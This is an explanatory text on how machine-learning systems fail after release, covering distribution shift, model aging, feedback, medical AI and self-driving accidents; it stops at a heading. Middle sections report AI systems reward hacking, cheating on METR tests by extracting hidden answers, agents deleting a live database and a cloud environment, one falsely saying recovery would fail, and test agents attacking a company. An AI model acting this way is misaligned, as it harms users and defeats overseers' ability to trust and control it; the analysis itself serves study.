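The proof compares the tested model with an ideal model, the one with the lowest combined error in the old and new conditions. In the new conditions, the tested model can be wrong only where the ideal model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher in the new conditions than in the old ones, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The tested model's error rate in the new conditions is therefore at most e_old + d/2 + λ, where λ is the sum of the ideal model's error rates in the old and new conditions.

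Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time in its tests. Suppose also that the pair of models whose disagreement rate changes most disagree on 10% of the old inputs and 30% of the new ones, a difference of 20 points. If the ideal model's error rates are 2% in the old conditions and 3% in the new, they add up to 5%. The tested model's error rate in the new conditions is then at most 5 + 20 + 5, or 30%, and it could be far lower.

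In practice, engineers can rarely calculate even a number as loose as that. To estimate λ, they need correct answers from the new conditions, and Ben-David and colleagues admit that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to borrow a model from elsewhere. In their own experiments on product reviews, λ was small enough to ignore because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. A hospital can't assume that λ is small for its patients.

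The term d is also a problem, because computing it exactly is impractical even for simple models and the usual estimate is too low. A guarantee needs a figure that is certainly high enough. For neural networks, d is often close to its maximum. Zech and colleagues found that a model can almost always tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. A model that uses this ability to answer "yes" for one system and "no" for the other will disagree with a model that always answers "no" on almost every image from the first system and almost none from the second. This makes d/2 close to 1, which is an error rate of 100%, so the formula gives no useful limit on errors.

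The allowance for limited data can be larger still. Ben-David and colleagues used simple models with about 1,600 parameters and had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the full formula adds about 9.7 to the limit, although an error rate cannot be higher than 1.

Later researchers have proved many variants. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25, none of which its proposers had calculated in full. They calculated four promising ones for two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and reading chest X-rays. All four limits came out above 100%.

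The formulas for these limits add a penalty for how far training moves a model from its starting point. Breitholtz and Johansson made the penalty much smaller by first training briefly on part of the data, taking the result as the starting point, and calculating the limit on the rest. Some of the limits then became useful. But the conditions were favourable: the change was a pure covariate shift, and it brought no inputs of a kind that could not have occurred before. They note that nobody can verify a pure covariate shift statistically without right answers from the new conditions. A hospital that relied on such a guarantee would be assuming that the relation between symptoms and disease had not changed, even though it often wants to find out whether it has.

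### How quickly do models go out of date?

Without a usable guarantee, researchers have to measure what happens. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They simulated 20,000 releases at random dates. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and divided its error by its error when it was new, so a result of 2 means the error had doubled.

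The models got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for what counted as worse, so this figure may include many small declines. How the models declined is more informative. Some got worse gradually. Others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network did so after a year, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In a third group, the typical error stayed reasonable but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which someone looking only at the average could easily miss.

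An unchanged model gets worse only if its cases change, even if a graph of the outcomes looks steady. Vela and colleagues, who chose records without sudden jumps, therefore go too far when they conclude that the true causes of this "aging" lie in the models, not the data. But they are right that a graph of the outcomes is a poor guide to whether a model still works, and that the same change harms some models much more than others.

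More recent studies have found everything from a rapid collapse in performance to almost no decline. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model of user engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of online forums. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than guessing. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUC of 0.852, only slightly below the 0.878 of a model trained on patients from 2017. The bodily signs that a patient is close to death probably change much more slowly than what people discuss online.

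Holzinger and Colletti compared several model designs on the same tasks. One was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate models, which pick out small local details, scored about 93% on portraits from the years covered by their training data and 79% on later ones. The simplest model lost only half as much, but it fell from about 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best test score is often the least robust after release. The most accurate models did lose more accuracy, but on average they were still well ahead on later portraits, and they lost their lead only in the most distant years. On the task of sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about three points.

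A model can also keep its AUC while its predictions become less useful. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model estimated each patient's chance of admission from what the nurse recorded on arrival. They then ran it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its AUC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 it had scored on the earlier visits.

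The hospital would mainly use such a model to plan beds, by adding up the patients' chances of admission. The total was wrong by less than a tenth of a bed a day on the earlier visits, but by an average of 7.4 beds a day over the next six years. The AUC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if every estimate is a few points too high. With about 208 visits a day, an error of less than four percentage points per patient, always in the same direction, is enough to miscount by 7.4 beds. The comparison exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the model had learned from the earlier visits. Even so, a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have thought the model was improving. Regular retraining roughly halved the bed error.

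Language models also go out of date, because people keep writing about new events. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once, on news from January 2012, with one they updated every month. The older model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was up to about 30% higher on later news. They also tested methods that use a model's past versions to predict the parameters it will need later, but none consistently did better than using the latest version. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reports a similar decline in how well language models forecast events in the daily news.

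### When a system changes its own inputs

The changes described so far would have happened without the system. A system can also cause changes itself, when its output affects the cases it later receives. Engineers call this *feedback*, and they knew of it long before modern machine learning.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a failure from the 1970s and 1980s in adaptive controllers, devices that keep adjusting their own model of the machine they control. Some of these controllers worked well for a long time, suddenly made the machine swing back and forth, and then settled down again without repair. Engineers called this "bursting".

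Suppose, as a simplified example, that a controller heats and cools a room and models the temperature as a times its power setting plus b. The true values are a = 5 and b = 10, so a setting of 2 keeps the room at 20 degrees. If the setting stays at 2 for weeks, the controller learns only that 2a + b = 20, which is also true of a = 1 and b = 18. As in the epidemic example, many pairs of values fit the data equally well. Small errors in the thermometer readings can then push the controller's estimates from the right pair towards a wrong one while the room stays at 20 degrees.

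Now someone asks for 21 degrees. A controller that has drifted to a = 1 raises the setting by one, and the temperature jumps by five degrees to 25. To remove the extra four degrees, it cuts the setting by four, and the room drops to 5 degrees. Each correction is too large and makes the next one larger. But the swings also provide the missing information. Once the controller has readings at two different settings, only the true values fit them, and the controller becomes stable again. A real controller has noisier readings and more unknowns, so it may swing for longer before it recovers.

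Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers could not have predicted bursting, because it happened only when a controller was running a real plant. A short test would have missed it, because the controller's estimates drift only over a long calm period. That calm period helped cause the bursting, though engineers usually take long, quiet operation as evidence of safety.

A medical model that developers retrain on recent records could go through a similar cycle. In an invented example, the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, so the records show 20 patients with sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms. The warnings now look half as accurate as they were because doctors acted on them. A model retrained on these records will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If the alarm sounds only above 30%,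 the new version won't flag similar patients, doctors won't treat them early, and 40 in every 100 will develop sepsis. The next round of retraining will bring the alarm back. Real hospitals would have other ways to notice sick patients, but developers can't tell from the records alone whether an alarm was false or the treatment worked.

### A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known medical model that performed worse outside its original tests is also a sepsis alarm. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and Epic, which makes software for managing patient records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model to predict the condition. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive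 Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in their study the model caught only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were true.

Only about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so some of those false alarms were unavoidable. Wong and colleagues' figures imply a specificity of about 83%. If 20% of the patients had developed sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have been right in about a third of its alarms, compared with 69% for the detector in the earlier example. Low prevalence therefore made the alarms less reliable, but the model was also poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The test can't show how much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from differences in the patients, the years or the criteria for sepsis.

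*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the model have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic had claimed. Some of this variation may come from differences in method, such as whether researchers score each patient once or every prediction made during the stay. Still, a hospital that bought the model because of its published score could not have known where in that range its own result would fall.

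Epic has since produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest of these is about as good as the best earlier results, which is a big improvement. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff received many alarms, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

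### Patients who ask a chatbot

Users are part of a system's operating conditions too, but many tests leave them out. Developers usually test a medical chatbot by giving it a complete, well-written description of a case, but real patients have to decide what to mention.

Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, measured the difference in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a person with a medical problem, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

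When the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the participants without a model.

The models could recognise these conditions, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Participants often left out important symptoms. In many conversations, the model mentioned the right condition but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient, as some developers do to save money. These simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how much the chatbots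 helped.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Developers have also replaced all three models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. To find out, someone would have to repeat the trial with people. A higher score on written cases would not show whether they are, because the old models already scored almost 95% on naming conditions.

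### Recalls and complaints

Makers and regulators learn about many problems with medical devices only after hospitals start using the devices. According to Reuters, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least 1,357 devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022. In a 2025 study that Reuters describes, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

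A recall within a year is more likely to come from a fault that was there from the start than from slow change in the outside world. The fault may have nothing to do with the AI, because makers also recall devices for ordinary software errors and faulty parts. The early timing may also be partly due to how new these devices are, since any recall of a device that has been on sale for only eleven months must have come in its first year. The 43% could be compared fairly with the figure for older kinds of device only if every device in the study had been on sale for at least twelve months.

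Reuters also investigated complaints about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The device had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Up to then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of the cases the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

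Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both have sued. One lawsuit claims that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

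Integra is right on that last point. The FDA doesn't intend these reports to establish causes, and they may be incomplete. They also don't include the number of operations, so nobody can work out a failure rate from them. If surgeons used TruDi far more often after 2021, the number of reports would have risen even if the device was as safe as before, and publicity about AI may have made people more likely to report problems. But an increase from eight reports in about three years to more than 100 in about four is large enough to investigate. Engineers could run the old and new software on the same recorded operations and compare how accurately each version locates the instruments.

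## How can a system cause harm by a solution nobody foresaw?

A system can also go wrong when nothing around it has changed, by reaching its stated goal in a way its designers never considered. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the goal is the reward a program collects during training. Specification gaming is a way of acting, unlike a shortcut, which is a pattern in data. A program that does it can get an excellent test score, because tests often use the same scoring as training.

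### Why more search makes a loophole more likely

An *optimiser* is a procedure that tries many possible solutions and keeps the one that scores best. If the designers want something but leave it out of the score, it will not affect which solution the optimiser keeps.

Suppose a simple optimiser tries strategies at random. One strategy in 100 does the job as intended and earns 100 points. One in 10,000 exploits a loophole, which earns 120 points but is useless to the people who wanted the job done. All other strategies earn nothing. If q is the share of strategies that use the loophole, the chance of finding at least one of them in n tries is

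1 − (1 − q)^n.

The optimiser always prefers 120 points to 100, so this is also the chance that it ends up with the loophole.

| Strategies tried | Ends with the intended behaviour | Ends with the loophole | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 62.8% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 102 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 113 |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 120 |

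The average score rises in every row, but the chance of getting the intended behaviour rises to a peak of about 95% at around 460 tries and then falls almost to zero. A company that stopped at 1,000 tries would probably be pleased with its method. If it then paid for a hundred times as much computing, it would almost certainly get a product that scored higher but was useless.

Once designers know about the loophole, they can lower its reward below 100 points, so that more searching favours the intended behaviour. But the chance of finding it in 100 tries is only 1%.

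Real training makes small improvements to earlier attempts rather than picking strategies at random, so a loophole can be easier or harder to reach than you would expect from its rarity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that modern neural networks make the old problem of systems exploiting loopholes more dangerous because they can discover unintuitive strategies. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for providing coverage to users and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

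### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known observed case, which involves the computer game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of this boat race is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

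In a boat-racing game, a trained program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and went round in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing programs. By score alone, a boat that never finished the race would have ranked above the human players. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording how well a program does the real task separately from its training reward. Here, counting finished races would have been enough to reveal the problem.

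Designers often reward steps towards a goal because a program that moves at random may never reach the goal and so never learn what it is. Google DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show how such rewards can change which behaviour is best. There is a way to avoid this, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) summarises. The designer gives every situation s a value φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is

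γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is a number equal to 1 or slightly below it that makes later rewards count for less.

If γ is 1 and φ is the distance the boat has covered along the course, moving ten metres forward earns ten points and moving ten metres back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing. In the real game, every circle earned the points for three targets. Rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best, so they can't correct a main objective that was wrong from the start.

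### Can anyone write a score without loopholes?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the problem. It compares the true reward, which measures what people want, with a *proxy*, the imperfect score a program is trained on. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward.

This condition is very demanding. Suppose racing earns 100 points an hour, drifting earns nothing, and the boat's designers have cut the reward for circling to 90. A program that races half the time and drifts the other half averages 50 points an hour. If it switches to circling all the time, its score rises to 90, but it no longer races. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though racing all the time now earns the highest score.

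Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a program does each thing. If two rewards use different weights, some change in the program's behaviour will usually raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a program can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. Leaving terms out of the reward to make the task narrower doesn't usually help.

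*Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes this to mean that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. That is a fair reading, but the theorem shows only that a harmful improvement in the score exists, not that training will find one or how much harm it would do. The boat with the reduced circling reward might learn to race well if its training began with some good racing.

### A circuit that used the quirks of its chip

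An optimiser can also exploit the physical world. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that showed this with an electronic circuit no person designed.

He used a ten-by-ten corner of a chip whose small logic cells can be reconnected by software. A string of 1,800 binary digits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, ideally by outputting five volts for one and zero for the other.

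The task would be trivial with a clock to time the incoming signal, but Thompson provided no clock or other outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

Thompson searched for a solution with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. The chip then received ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order, and the string's score was the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two kinds. The algorithm kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the better strings. Thompson ran this for 5,000 generations. At five seconds a test, that is about 14.5 days of testing, which fits the two to three weeks he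 reports.

Even this simple score had a loophole. A circuit that only copied its input to its output should have scored zero, but it could score higher because the measuring equipment reacted slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson adjusted the formula to give them zero.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant five volts regardless of its input. Around generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the circuit seemed to work perfectly, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100.

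To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the output got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, including some with no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these constant severely reduced performance, although its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. Later attempts to simulate the circuit, or to build it from separate chips, did not reproduce its behaviour.

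Human designers avoid relying on such effects, which vary from chip to chip. They divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can interact so they can predict what the circuit will do. The genetic algorithm didn't need to predict what a circuit would do because it could use the measured result.

The circuit worked somewhat less well outside the conditions in which it had evolved. It was perfect over the ten-degree range of temperatures in the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered a small fraction of the time. When he loaded the circuit onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different circuit from the final generation was almost perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored full performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

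More recent chips show a larger effect. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-designed circuit onto four chips of the same model. Its speed differed by at most about 6% between chips. They then evolved a circuit that produces regular pulses and copied it to three other chips. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at a completely different rate. The evolved circuit also stopped working on its original chip when they heated it to 62°C, and recovered when the chip cooled.

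Thompson scored each circuit on its response to ten tones, using one chip in one room. The score did not require a circuit to work on every chip of that model, so the search did not favor circuits that would. He proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures, which would add that requirement to the score. But he had also wanted the search to find designs that engineers would not consider, and he thought it reasonable to claim that this one used much less silicon than a human design would have needed. A developer who ruled out every unexpected solution would also lose such gains.

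### Agents can find a new route on their first attempt

Thompson's search tested about 250,000 candidate circuits before producing a finished one, and he could inspect the result in his laboratory. An agent built on a language model can arrive at an unforeseen solution much faster. It receives a task in ordinary words, plans, runs a command and reads the result. If the command fails, it can look for another way. People may therefore first see a loophole when an agent uses it in a customer's live system.

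*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes specification gaming, in which a model exploits flaws in a task it receives after release, from reward hacking, which happens in training. It tests models in eight settings, five of which have nothing to do with coding. The two problems are connected because a model that earned rewards through loopholes in training may keep looking for them afterwards. A familiar example outside coding is *sycophancy*, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

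### The deletion of a database at Replit

The software company Replit sells an agent that builds programs from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent for a project. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the data would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work".

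Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the databases its agent uses during development from those that hold live data. It also improved its recovery system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

Nobody has shown why the agent deleted the data. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned it, one of its answers was that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That answer is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, and the same agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It is also unclear whether this was specification gaming, because there is no sign that deleting the data brought the agent closer to any goal. The agent may simply have made a mistake, with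 disastrous results because its permissions allowed it to delete the data.

### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The cause of a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is disputed. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported early in 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use. According to The Standard's account of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

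Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. In its view, the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

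The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without affecting customers.

Amazon is probably right that the agent could not have caused the interruption without access settings that let it delete the environment. But the settings don't explain why the agent chose deletion. If its task was to fix a fault, deleting everything and rebuilding it might well have worked, and would have been a success under an objective that didn't mention keeping the service running. This is a guess, because the published accounts don't include the engineers' instructions.

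A few months later, Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, held a meeting about its own outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI for which safeguards weren't fully established. Fortune (2026) reports that a reference to AI's role was deleted before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The note doesn't establish what happened with Kiro, but it suggests that some people at Amazon took the risk more seriously than the company's public statements implied.

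### A test result that depends on how cheating is counted

Outsiders have little evidence of what the agent was doing in the Replit and Kiro cases, but tests provide more evidence of how agents behave. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

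METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

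| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon could be below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon could be above 16 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon could be exactly 16 hours.

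METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody knows. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models.

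The right rule for scoring cheating also depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants working software should count a cheating attempt as a failure, because the attempt doesn't produce any. But someone assessing what a model could do to a computer system should take the cheating seriously as a skill.

METR also thinks the exact wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the detected rate may not carry over to other tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

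METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in the rate of detected cheating is therefore not enough to show that models are cheating less.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

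### A badly written objective or too much access?

Some people blame the objective in these cases, because the system did what it was rewarded for. Others blame access, because the system could reach something it should not have been able to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers have to rewrite, from gaps in the environment, which they have to close. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

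The failure in the boat race came almost entirely from the objective. The program could only steer a boat in a game, and the game allowed every move it made. Stricter permissions would have helped only if someone had known to close off the lagoon.

The agent's access explains the data loss at Replit better than the wording of its instructions does. A code freeze is a clear instruction, and better wording would probably not have made much difference. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the software still allowed the agent to delete live data. Limiting the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss whatever made it act as it did, which is a large practical advantage when nobody can establish the cause.

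An agent's objective includes more than the user's instructions. Its training rewarded some ways of finishing tasks over others, and it can keep using the rewarded methods even when the instructions forbid them. METR's definition of cheating includes using methods that the task disallows, so a model can cheat by breaking a correct instruction. In such a case, the developer's training reward may have been flawed.

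Access alone is also a weak explanation, because many employees have permission to delete important things and almost never do. Testing Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same interruption would require comparing how often people and agents with the same permissions make destructive changes. The Decoder reports that Amazon has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but Amazon's public statement contains no figures. The company also has an interest in the answer, because it sells Kiro. GeekWire describes the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. Whoever configured the system is responsible if a setting was the cause, but the agent's maker bears at least some responsibility if the cause was the agent's choice.

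Access seems the better explanation of why the losses at Replit and AWS were possible, and it is also easier to fix than an agent's habits. Limiting access helps less when an agent games a task using only the permissions the task requires. A coding agent has to be able to edit code, which is enough to let it write a program that passes the tests without doing the job. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also used flaws in the test to reach information that the testers had meant to hide. An access limit protects only as well as the software that enforces it, and an agent with a strong enough incentive may find a way round it.

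It isn't known which of these causes is more common. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* notes that most recorded cases come from people who noticed odd behaviour after a system had been trained or released. A burning boat going in circles is easy to notice, but a program that passes all its tests with a half-finished repair looks like a success and may never be recorded.

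## What do investigated accidents show?

A serious road accident is harder to overlook than a half-finished software repair, and a self-driving car logs what it detected and how it responded. Investigators used such logs to reconstruct two accidents, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. They found no broken part in either car that could explain the accident.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

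On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing her bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to trace the software's decisions second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

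The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". For most classes, it then assigned the object a goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's past positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new.

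| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
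| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was walking across the road all this time. Her past positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them.

The software also never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it did not assign a goal to a pedestrian there. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

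Uber knew that people cross roads in such places. Its training for test-car operators covered jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met them. As with the false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander, people in the organisation knew about the condition, but the software did not allow for it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, always with a person there to take over. Even if none of those trips had ended in a serious crash, the upper limit on the rate of serious crashes under the 3/n rule would still have been about one in 17,000 trips.

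### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after the second was up, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

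The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and a rate of increase of 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. By a rough calculation, immediate full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 miles an hour. Removing the one-second delay but keeping the slow build-up would have cut it only to about 35.

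Within both limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software had classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Because of this wrong prediction, the car did not brake while ordinary braking could still have saved her.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars might interfere, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

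### The operator and the company

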